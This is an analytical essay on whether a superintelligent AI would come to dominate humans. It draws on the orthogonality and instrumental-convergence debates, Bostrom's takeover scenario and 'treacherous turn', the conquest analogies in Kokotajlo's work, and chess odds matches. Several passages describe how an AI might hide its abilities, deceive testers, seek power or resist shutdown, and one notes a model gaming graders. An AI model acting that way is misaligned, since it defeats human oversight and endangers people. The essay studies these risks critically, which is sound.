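Whether dominance follows from superior intelligence depends partly on what "intelligence" means. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 others: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) similarly counts behaviour as intelligent if it is complex and helps to achieve goals. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes.

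Such definitions nearly include dominance. If a machine is far better than humans at achieving its goals in almost every situation, including those in which humans oppose it, it will usually get its way when its goals conflict with ours. This follows from the definition, without any further argument about power or defences.

However, defining superintelligence this way makes the capability gap much harder to establish. One would have to show that a machine could overcome armed, organised and suspicious opponents, which is the point in dispute. Its ability to prove theorems or write software would not be enough.

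Intelligence can instead mean skill at reasoning, or working out what is true and which plan would succeed. Tests can measure much of this, and AI systems already do parts of it better than any human. But under this definition, it is an open question whether better reasoning defeats opponents who have more money, weapons and legal authority. An argument is flawed if it uses test results to show that an AI reasons better than humans, then draws conclusions that would follow only if the AI were also better at achieving its goals.

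Even Legg and Hutter's definition does not guarantee that a more intelligent agent would dominate. Their formal measure adds up an agent's expected success in every environment that a computer could simulate, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Our world of eight billion people would need an enormously long program, so it would have almost no weight, and an agent could fail in it and still have a nearly perfect score.

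Some definitions of the singularity include machine control over humans. Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as growth in intelligence that continues until artificial agents are firmly in control of human destiny. The hypothesis would then be false if highly intelligent machines still took orders from people, however fast their intelligence had grown. Vinge's definition requires only a mind greater than ours.

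The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He asks people to think of it as a collective, self-regulating system rather than a machine that acts on its own. If a society counts as a superintelligence, people have long lived within one, but that does not show what would happen if a superintelligence included no people.

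### Goals that need not resemble ours

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom supports it by pointing out that an artificial mind need not have the motives of a social species, such as loyalty to a group, resentment of free-riders or concern for reputation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often replace this claim with the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely.

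The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the common remark that most possible goals leave no place for humans. Developers train systems on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, rather than drawing goals at random from all the possible ones. How often this gives a system goals that people can live with depends on the training methods, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on how companies train AI.

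Present systems offer some evidence against the hope that better reasoning will automatically bring better aims. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, and failing to understand instructions is very different from desiring power.

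Some philosophers object that a mind intelligent enough to dominate us would also be intelligent enough to question its goals. Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but at a higher level. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two can be combined into a valid argument.

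Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Told to play as well as possible, the computer realises that this requires more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival, and it might conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to secure them. A real chess program cannot reason like this because it has no information about anything outside the board. The imagined computer has to consider the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, and they compare it to the difference between a soldier who follows orders and a general who decides which battles are worth fighting.

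They argue that a machine that can step back this far should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth a human life. They list thoughts that an advanced Go-playing system is supposed to have, such as that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and thoughts it is supposed to lack, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. The division between the two lists seems arbitrary to them.

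In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could have all these thoughts and still keep its goal. He imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so it usually keeps its original goal.

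Häggström also notes that "having a thought" can mean either considering an idea or accepting it. A superintelligence could consider the idea that killing all humans would be bad, just as it could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would not necessarily accept either. To a machine that values only winning at Go, "bad" means fewer wins, so it would judge that killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same.

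Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip it found, but offer to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine would then switch goals, because doing so would result in more paperclips. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could motivate a machine whatever its goals. Thorstad notes that gains in general intelligence might improve moral reasoning, which would count against the orthogonality thesis if the machines were suitably motivated to act on that reasoning.

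Häggström shows that a brilliant mind can have a terrible goal without contradiction, which is enough to answer the charge that the argument is invalid. But his reply assumes a machine that already has a single fixed goal and judges everything by it. People do not seem to be like that, and he grants that it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. Nobody has shown that training produces machines with such a goal, so Müller and Cannon's doubt still applies to the machines engineers will actually build. Müller and Cannon also accept that a very capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

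### Whether any goal gives a reason to seek power

The argument for instrumental convergence is that an agent will usually get more of whatever it wants if it continues to exist, has more resources and keeps its present goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalises this idea mathematically. In a simple example of the reasoning, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, the best one requires staying on in three cases out of four. If the agent could choose from 99 outcomes by staying on, the figure would be 99 per cent.

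Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with suitable symmetries, keeping options open is the best strategy for most goals. The result assumes agents that choose perfectly and gives all possible goals equal weight, so it does not predict the behaviour of trained systems, whose goals come from their training. Keeping options open is also a modest kind of power, which an agent might secure by being useful to people.

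In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked which choices a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to favour. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choices that give it more options later.

These biases can be slight. Suppose an agent assigns each of four outcomes, A to D, a random value between 0 and 1. It can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. The coin toss is best only 29 per cent of the time, rather than the third expected without bias, because averaging two values makes a very high result less likely.

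Gallow found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself. An agent with random desires might dislike what the world becomes when it takes those resources. He concluded that rational choice gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would end in catastrophe by default. A defender can answer that real goals are not random. Many goals that people might give a machine, such as curing diseases or making money, are easier to achieve with more resources. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on a claim about particular goals rather than a general truth about rational agents.

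Even the claim that an agent would preserve its goals is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that it is not irrational for an agent to give up a goal. In their view, rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, and once it has dropped a goal it no longer needs the means to it. This is persuasive for agents that reason about ends roughly as people do, but less so for Häggström's paperclip machine, which chooses each action by the number of paperclips that will result. That machine would judge a change of goal in the same way, and would usually reject it because fewer paperclips would result.

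Drexler has attacked a different assumption, that a superintelligence would be a single agent with aims of its own. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the tacit assumptions behind arguments about existential risk and found that those arguments treat AI as a potentially autonomous agent and centre on intelligences that seek power. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed that advanced AI could instead take the form of many services, each doing a particular job within limits on time and resources. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design. Another would develop new services, so the collection could come to cover every task that people want done.

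In this model, AI could improve AI and exceed humans at everything without any machine pursuing goals for the world as a whole. People would decide which services to use and how to combine them. Drexler still holds a similar view in his later series *AI Prospects*, where he tries to recast general intelligence as a set of capabilities that people can extend, rather than as something like a person.

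The standard objection to Drexler's services model is that customers want agents, because a system that can run a project by itself is worth more than one that has to wait for instructions at every step. AI companies now sell agents that work alone for days, which partly confirms this. But an agent can still be a service in Drexler's sense. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, worked on a set question within a fixed budget and stopped early. The services model therefore shows that great capability does not require open-ended goals, though someone may still build a machine that has them.

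### From capability to power

A machine that sought power would also need the means to gain it. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A system that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five. In his takeover scenario, a system first becomes superintelligent, then hides its abilities and intentions while it prepares. It acts openly only when it is too strong to stop.

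*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which an AI that perfectly understood human thinking could use words alone to get people to do what it wanted, so letting it send emails would give it vast power. This claim needs separate evidence, because an AI that understood people might still be unable to persuade them to do whatever it wanted.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that a highly capable AI would also be powerful. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide "intelligence" into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They expect people and organisations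 to keep control of AI even when it is far more advanced, and controlling it to become a growing share of human work.

A diagram by Narayanan and Kapoor contrasts two views of how an increase in capability might lead to a loss of control. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence treat a more capable model as a more powerful one almost by definition, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can weaken or break the link between capability and power. For example, a company could have a system that manages money better than any banker and still not give it the authority to make payments.

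The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Games such as Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning because their designers removed almost everything else. In the real world, he argues, power comes more from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he is the best planner on Earth. If intelligence meant success at achieving goals, a president would become far more intelligent on taking office, which is an odd result.

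Patel also notes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. He attributes this to the benefits that intelligent people bring to those around them. The comparison suggests that one brilliant machine among billions of people might achieve little by itself. But many thousands of copies of an AI system can run at once, which may make AI more like a nation than like a gifted individual.

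People in authority depend on others to carry out their orders, and those others can refuse. A machine would face the same limit as long as it needed human workers, soldiers and officials. If other machines did that work, the limit would weaken, and Patel's observation about presidents would no longer be reassuring. AI's ability to replace human cooperation may therefore matter more than its advantage in reasoning.

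The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this. It rejects, among others, the theses that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people can control AI safely without giving it acceptable goals. The dispute about superintelligence matters most here, because Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of it incoherent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that their account of how people and AI would divide the work does not apply to superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what would come after the world they describe.

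So their distinction works better as a correction to the argument than as a refutation. It shows that predicting dominance requires explaining how a capable system would gain power, but not that a system much more capable than they envisage would fail to gain it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe their central thesis as a way of understanding cause and effect between AI and society, and as a very weak claim.

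Kapoor and Narayanan developed the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They criticise the belief that superintelligence would overcome these limits, and observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics hold it. On that belief, questions about institutions do not matter because superintelligence is all-powerful, but here too its power is assumed by definition rather than argued for.

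Their main example is clinical trials of new drugs, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Such delays are good evidence that useful technology spreads slowly among people who follow the rules, but weaker evidence about a machine trying to take power, which would not wait for approval. However, even a hostile machine would need equipment, energy and materials, and would have to get them without alerting anyone who could stop it.

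### Whether defences would hold

People could respond to a dangerous system by switching it off, restricting it or using other systems against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the ability of AI systems to affect things that matter and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control.

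Control over AI can be adequate even while AI's capability is growing faster. Suppose that, on some common scale, capability starts at 10 and gains 5 a year, while control starts at 50 and gains 2. Capability catches up a little every year, but control stays ahead for 13 years. Nobody has such a scale, so nobody can say when capability would overtake control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that control can fail well before AI surpasses humans at everything, if people deploy limited systems widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

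Those who expect defences to fail argue mainly that technology may favour the attacker, who needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to protect everything, and that the failure would be permanent. Bostrom writes that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences. He also warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its plans, then turns on people once it is strong. If this is possible, a long record of good behaviour is poor evidence of safety.

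The treacherous turn makes the argument harder to test, because good and bad behaviour would both be consistent with it. To carry it out, the machine must have a long-term goal, understand its situation and keep up the deception through every test, including tests by people looking for deception. Earlier systems that were worse at deceiving would probably give some warning, though the people who saw it might not act on it.

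Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means limiting the harm and recovering when something goes wrong. With Bommasani, they call it the most neglected defence and treat alignment, the effort to give AI acceptable goals, as only one of many. Under Drexler's services model, people could also use some AI systems to check the work of others. Both defences suit a world in which dangerous systems are only somewhat ahead of the rest, and neither would help much against a system that already had a decisive strategic advantage. Their value therefore depends on whether any system could gain that advantage before others caught up.

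### A mind that could dominate but does not want to

A superior intelligence could have power over humans without harming them. Vinge imagined a "willing slave" with a thousand times our abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He thought that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human, whose nature evolved through deadly competition. People could live well under such a mind, but if they did so only because it chose to let them, it would still have the power to dominate them, and they would have no protection if its goals changed.

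Better moral judgement would not guarantee human survival either. Müller and Cannon, who think a superintelligence might reflect on its goals, note some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. They do not advocate this view, and they add that extinction could come about without harming anyone. Still, a mind with better ethics than ours might not share our attachment to our own species.

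Vinge described a "Meta-Golden Rule" that might give a superior mind a reason to be kind. He attributed the idea to Good, although he could not find where Good had published it, and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Most of his friends did not believe in it, and he admitted that its payoff in game theory was hard to state. Following the ordinary golden rule can benefit you because the people you treat well may return the favour, but inferiors have little to offer, so the reward would have to come from someone more powerful.

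The calculation can still favour kindness if kindness takes few resources. Suppose a superintelligence could leave humans in peace by giving up a thousandth of its resources, and believed that a stronger mind might one day take everything from it if it had treated its inferiors badly. Kindness would then be worthwhile if the chance of this were above one in a thousand. But a stronger mind might not care how the superintelligence had treated its inferiors, or might prefer an AI that had used every resource efficiently. A superintelligence that was certain it had no superior would not have this reason to be kind, and would spare us only if it already cared about us.

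## Evidence from animals, conquests and human societies

People often use the position of less intelligent animals in a world with humans to picture what a superior machine might do to us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage from *Human Compatible*, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

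Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species, and that because we will build machines more intelligent than ourselves, we will have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than we are. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, which gorillas have very little of. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s and now number around 1,000 thanks to conservation, according to the website Information Matters.

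The human record with other species shows that displacement, the gravest form of dominance, does not require hostility. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that humans helped drive woolly mammoths and Neanderthals to extinction, and that we often harm other species merely by putting our own goals first. But our relationship with animals has little in common with AI's relationship to us beyond a gap in intelligence. Developers can test, retrain or switch off an AI system, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Humans also evolved in competition for food and territory, so they already wanted much of what gorillas had. An argument from this comparison must separately establish that a machine would want what we have.

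Russell himself rejects measuring machine intelligence on a single scale, because machines' abilities are so uneven. His examples are a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program, for which the reverse is true. Humans outdo gorillas in nearly every mental ability that matters in a conflict, so the comparison would not fit a machine that was far ahead of us in some abilities and behind in others.

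Neanderthals are a closer comparison. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the last other minds that spoke and built technology died out about 40,000 years ago, wholly or partly because of us. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so they were not obviously much less intelligent. Either a small difference in intelligence was enough, or modern humans had some other advantage.

### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

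The gorilla problem rests on the assumption that intelligence made humans dominant. The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker developed an influential version of this view, in which humans occupy a "cognitive niche". Other animals have mental skills that fit particular environments, while humans can reason about cause and effect and so improvise tools and traps anywhere.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that no human is nearly intelligent enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in any one habitat. They say people succeed because they learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations, often without understanding why it works. One of their examples is the expedition of the British explorer John Franklin, whose ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. He had a select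 crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Everyone died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived.

The two expeditions are an imperfect comparison because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. A better test comes from the Polar Inuit of Greenland, who lost many of their older people to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but could not make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the population grew again. The Polar Inuit were presumably as intelligent in 1850 as in 1810, so lost knowledge explains their decline better than a change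 in intelligence does.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared chimpanzees and orangutans with children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did better on social ones. Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills* reports that Herrmann took this as evidence against the idea that humans differ from apes through greater general intelligence. However, the tests are weak evidence about adults because a toddler's brain has years of development ahead.

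The timing of our rise also fits the cultural explanation. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but 70,000 years ago the species still numbered perhaps a few hundred thousand, according to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz 2026). So for most of our history, human brains did not bring anything like dominance. Still, culture needs minds that can absorb it. A chimpanzee could not have learned from the Netsilik as Amundsen did, and Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably more intelligent than chimpanzees.

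If humans rose to dominance because of individual intelligence, one machine with much more of it might do the same. If culture made the difference, a brilliant machine working alone is less of a threat, and it matters more how well machines learn from others and pass on what they learn. The cultural explanation is still not very reassuring, because training on a large part of what humans have written gives AI models much of our culture from the start. Copies of a model can also share what they learn far faster than people can teach their children.

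Some knowledge would still be hard to acquire by thinking. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible only after long soaking and toasting. A clever cook might shorten the process once the root no longer tasted bitter, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste cause serious harm over many years, so people are safer following tradition than their own reasoning. A machine could read about manioc, but if nobody had recorded such a danger, it would have to wait for the results of a long trial, as with a new drug.

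### Animals that hold out

Many animals do well without matching human intelligence. In a 1998 email exchange with colleagues, Hal Finney observed that lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around people, though they understand nothing about us. A butterfly that avoids all large animals has a crude but useful model of humans as possible threats. Finney inferred that we might likewise predict some simple things about far superior minds.

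His argument is better evidence about prediction than about safety. Insects survive because they are small, breed quickly and live on very little, so killing every one would take more effort than it is worth. Humans are large, breed slowly, and use a lot of land and energy that a machine might want. In those respects we are more like gorillas than cockroaches. And although insects have escaped displacement, they have no say in what humans do.

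Even a determined effort to eradicate a less intelligent species can fail. Australians built a rabbit-proof fence between 1901 and 1907 and later released a virus to kill the rabbits, but the country still has them. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar point with the "Emu War", in which Australian soldiers went after emus with machine guns and the birds won by scattering.

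The details make the emus' victory less impressive. In November 1932 the army sent a few men with two machine guns against about 20,000 birds that were eating farmers' wheat. By 10 December their commander had reported 986 confirmed kills, about 5 per cent of the birds, from 9,860 rounds. The government refused later requests for troops and relied on a bounty, while farmers put up fences. Hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. The emus outmanoeuvred a small force using a poor method, but they never threatened human control of the land, and people soon found better methods.

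Cegłowski also imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. However well Hawking understands cats, he cannot talk one into it. Einstein could use force, but his intelligence would not help him then, and the cat might put up a good fight. The example shows that understanding a creature does not always make it possible to influence it. It is less useful as a guide to AI, because machines and humans share a language, while Hawking and the cat do not. It also covers only one brief encounter. Over a cat's lifetime, its owners decide where it lives and whether it breeds, so it remains under human control even if it stays out of the carrier.

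Vinge thought that subjection to a superhuman intelligence might be worse than extinction. He asked his readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals", and suggested that a post-human world might still use minds of about human ability as parts of larger systems, some of them only to process signals.

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) measures a system's complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of it per second. Some machines already exceed humans on this measure, but he sees nothing unique in that. He argues that earlier transitions, such as the formation of stars within galaxies or the mutual adaptation of plants and animals, led to coexistence rather than dominance, and that humans and machines could coexist too.

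Stars and galaxies do not compete, so their coexistence doesn't show whether beings that might compete would coexist. Broad groups of living things can also coexist while particular members disappear. Animals still live alongside humans, for example, even though mammoths are extinct. Chaisson writes that evolution has "few winners and mostly losers". His measure is also unrelated to control, since people control military jets, which by his figures score about 200 times as high as human society as a whole.

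Klotz questions whether human intelligence has been a success. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of those that have it. This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with lasting success. But dominance means prevailing when two parties meet, and a species can do that long before it destroys itself.

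### Cortés and the Aztec empire

Conquests offer a different kind of evidence, because both sides are human. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, used three of them to argue against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He warned that he was not a historian.

His main case is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés gathered local allies on the way to the city, entered it as a guest, and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large as his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and absorbed the survivors. In mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spanish, who fled with heavy losses.

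Cortés and the nearby city of Tlaxcala then raised a general revolt against the Aztecs. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault in May 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spanish made up about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of the army that took the city. Cortés's side might have had anywhere from about a quarter as many fighters as the Aztecs to two and a half times as many.

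The 500 men defeated the empire by becoming the leaders of one side in a war between large native armies. They later betrayed their allies and ruled both sides. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory attracts allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once.

The conquests in his other cases were less complete. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He also seized an emperor, but the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a plan to dominate Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He took strategic ports but left most of the surrounding empires in place.

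### Disease, allies, weapons and experience

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease was the main reason the conquest succeeded, citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*. If smallpox had already broken Aztec society, the conquest shows little about what a small force can do against a healthy society.

Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage. He added that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that the Aztecs who survived still put up an enormous fight. This is a good answer to the claim that disease alone explains the victory, but it leaves open how much disease weakened the Aztecs' leadership before the final assault. Kokotajlo also suggests that disease may have helped the Spanish dominate their allies afterwards. Disease played no part in Afonso's success,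 but holding ports is easier than ruling an empire, so his case does not show that Cortés could have won without it.

The role of local allies is harder to dispute. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the native peoples were hostile to one another and wanted help against the strongest local power. After the war, the Spanish kept much of the existing tribute system and ruled through local elites, in many places simply taking the previous empire's place.

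Weapons mattered too, but they did not make the Spanish invincible. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks experience made the difference. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such visitors. This is plausible, but he calls it a guess. A local leader would also not have been an outsider with no part in old feuds, as the Spanish were.

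Nobody has shown that the conquerors and the conquered differed in intelligence. They did differ in weapons, experience, immunity to disease and political unity. The conquests therefore show that a small group can outmanoeuvre and subjugate a much larger society, but not that greater intelligence lets it do so. Kokotajlo suggests that an advantage in intelligence might work as experience did. He adds that if the Spanish had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger. That would strengthen his claim that a small force can win, but it would weaken the link to intelligence, because luck, disease and weapons would then explain the result.

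The comparison also leaves out many differences between AI and the Spanish. The Spanish had bodies, could hold ground, and received reinforcements from home. A machine would need robots or human helpers, and Kokotajlo thinks a more likely conflict is one between people with AI advisers and people without them. In his scenario, the advisers become the real rulers. That would closely follow Cortés's pattern and would be easiest in a world as divided as Mexico was.

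A society with advance warning can do better. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, modernised its army and economy in response, and kept its independence. No conqueror has taken the whole world, which a decisive strategic advantage would allow. Another participant in the discussion noted that large empires before modern times seemed to stop at about 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and broke up within a generation in a war of succession. Slow communication and quarrelling heirs may explain these limits, and a machine might have neither problem.

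### Differences among people

Comparisons between individuals do involve differences in intelligence. Klotz cites 1997 work by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson in which cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of education, income and occupational status. A predictor that is strong by social science standards can still leave most of the variation unexplained. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, differences in intelligence would account for only 9 per cent of the variation in income.

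Intelligence alone cannot explain who holds great political power. About eight million people belong to the most intelligent 0.1 per cent of humanity, but there are only about 200 national leaders. Even if every leader came from that group, something else would have to explain why those 200 hold office and the rest do not. Motivation is one possible explanation. Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who spent his time lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*.

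Small advantages can lead to large differences in power. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a participant observed that the richest people are not a million times as intelligent, hard-working or lucky as the average person, but are good enough to stay at the top of a business that can grow to the size of the world economy. An AI with a modest lead might benefit in the same way, but so might anyone with another early advantage, such as an inheritance.

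Evidence from human societies may also understate the effect of a large gap in intelligence, because people differ much less from one another than a superhuman intelligence would differ from them. Suppose a person's power is the sum of their intelligence and everything else, such as wealth, contacts and luck, and that everything else varies three times as much as intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and power would then be about 0.3. Someone one standard deviation (a typical difference from the average) above the mean in intelligence would have more power than a person of average intelligence 59 per cent of the time. Someone ten standard deviations above the mean would have more power 99 per cent of the time, even though the rule relating intelligence to power is the same.

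Nobody knows whether such a rule would hold so far outside the human range. Extra intelligence might bring less and less power, or might make new kinds of power possible. The calculation also assumes that the machine is average in every other respect, but a real one might start without property, legal rights or a body. If those disadvantages were equivalent to losing ten standard deviations of intelligence, they would cancel its advantage and leave it only as powerful as an average person.

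## Evidence from games between unequal players

Chess players have long made up for differences in skill by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without a piece. Unlike conquests and incomes, games at odds can measure how large a disadvantage in resources a known advantage in skill can overcome. Chess programs, or engines, have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and they can now give odds to grandmasters.

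### How ratings measure skill

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, expresses a player's skill as a number. If player A's rating is D points higher than player B's, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players can each expect 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. With a gap of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent.

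Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that learned by playing more than 2.5 billion games against itself. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts its rating above 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2,833. With that gap, Carlsen could expect little more than one point from 100 games. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

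### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat the chess engine Leela 7–3 in a match that Leela played without one of its knights. *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives Navara's rapid chess rating as 2701, which ranked him 24th in the world. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds-playing versions on his home computers. Leela used its usual neural network and a setting called contempt, which makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) traces the match to this setting.

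Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds play, and the results changed quickly. The table gives time limits as minutes for the whole game plus seconds added for each move.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Awonder Liang (about 2670), December 2024 | 10 + 5 at first | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin (2473), January 2025 | 60 + 30 | 3.5 out of 8 |
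| Knight | Fabiano Caruana (world no. 2), January 2025 | 3 + 2 | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3 + 2 | 14 out of 16 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, summer 2025 | 3 + 2 | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters (average 2714), 2025 | mostly 3 + 2 | 44.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem (average 2166), November 2025 | 90 + 30 | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 at blitz), 2026 | 3 + 1 | 14 out of 34 |

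Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that other players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Many of these games were casual, and Kaufman thought Nakamura would have done somewhat better with some preparation and less talking.

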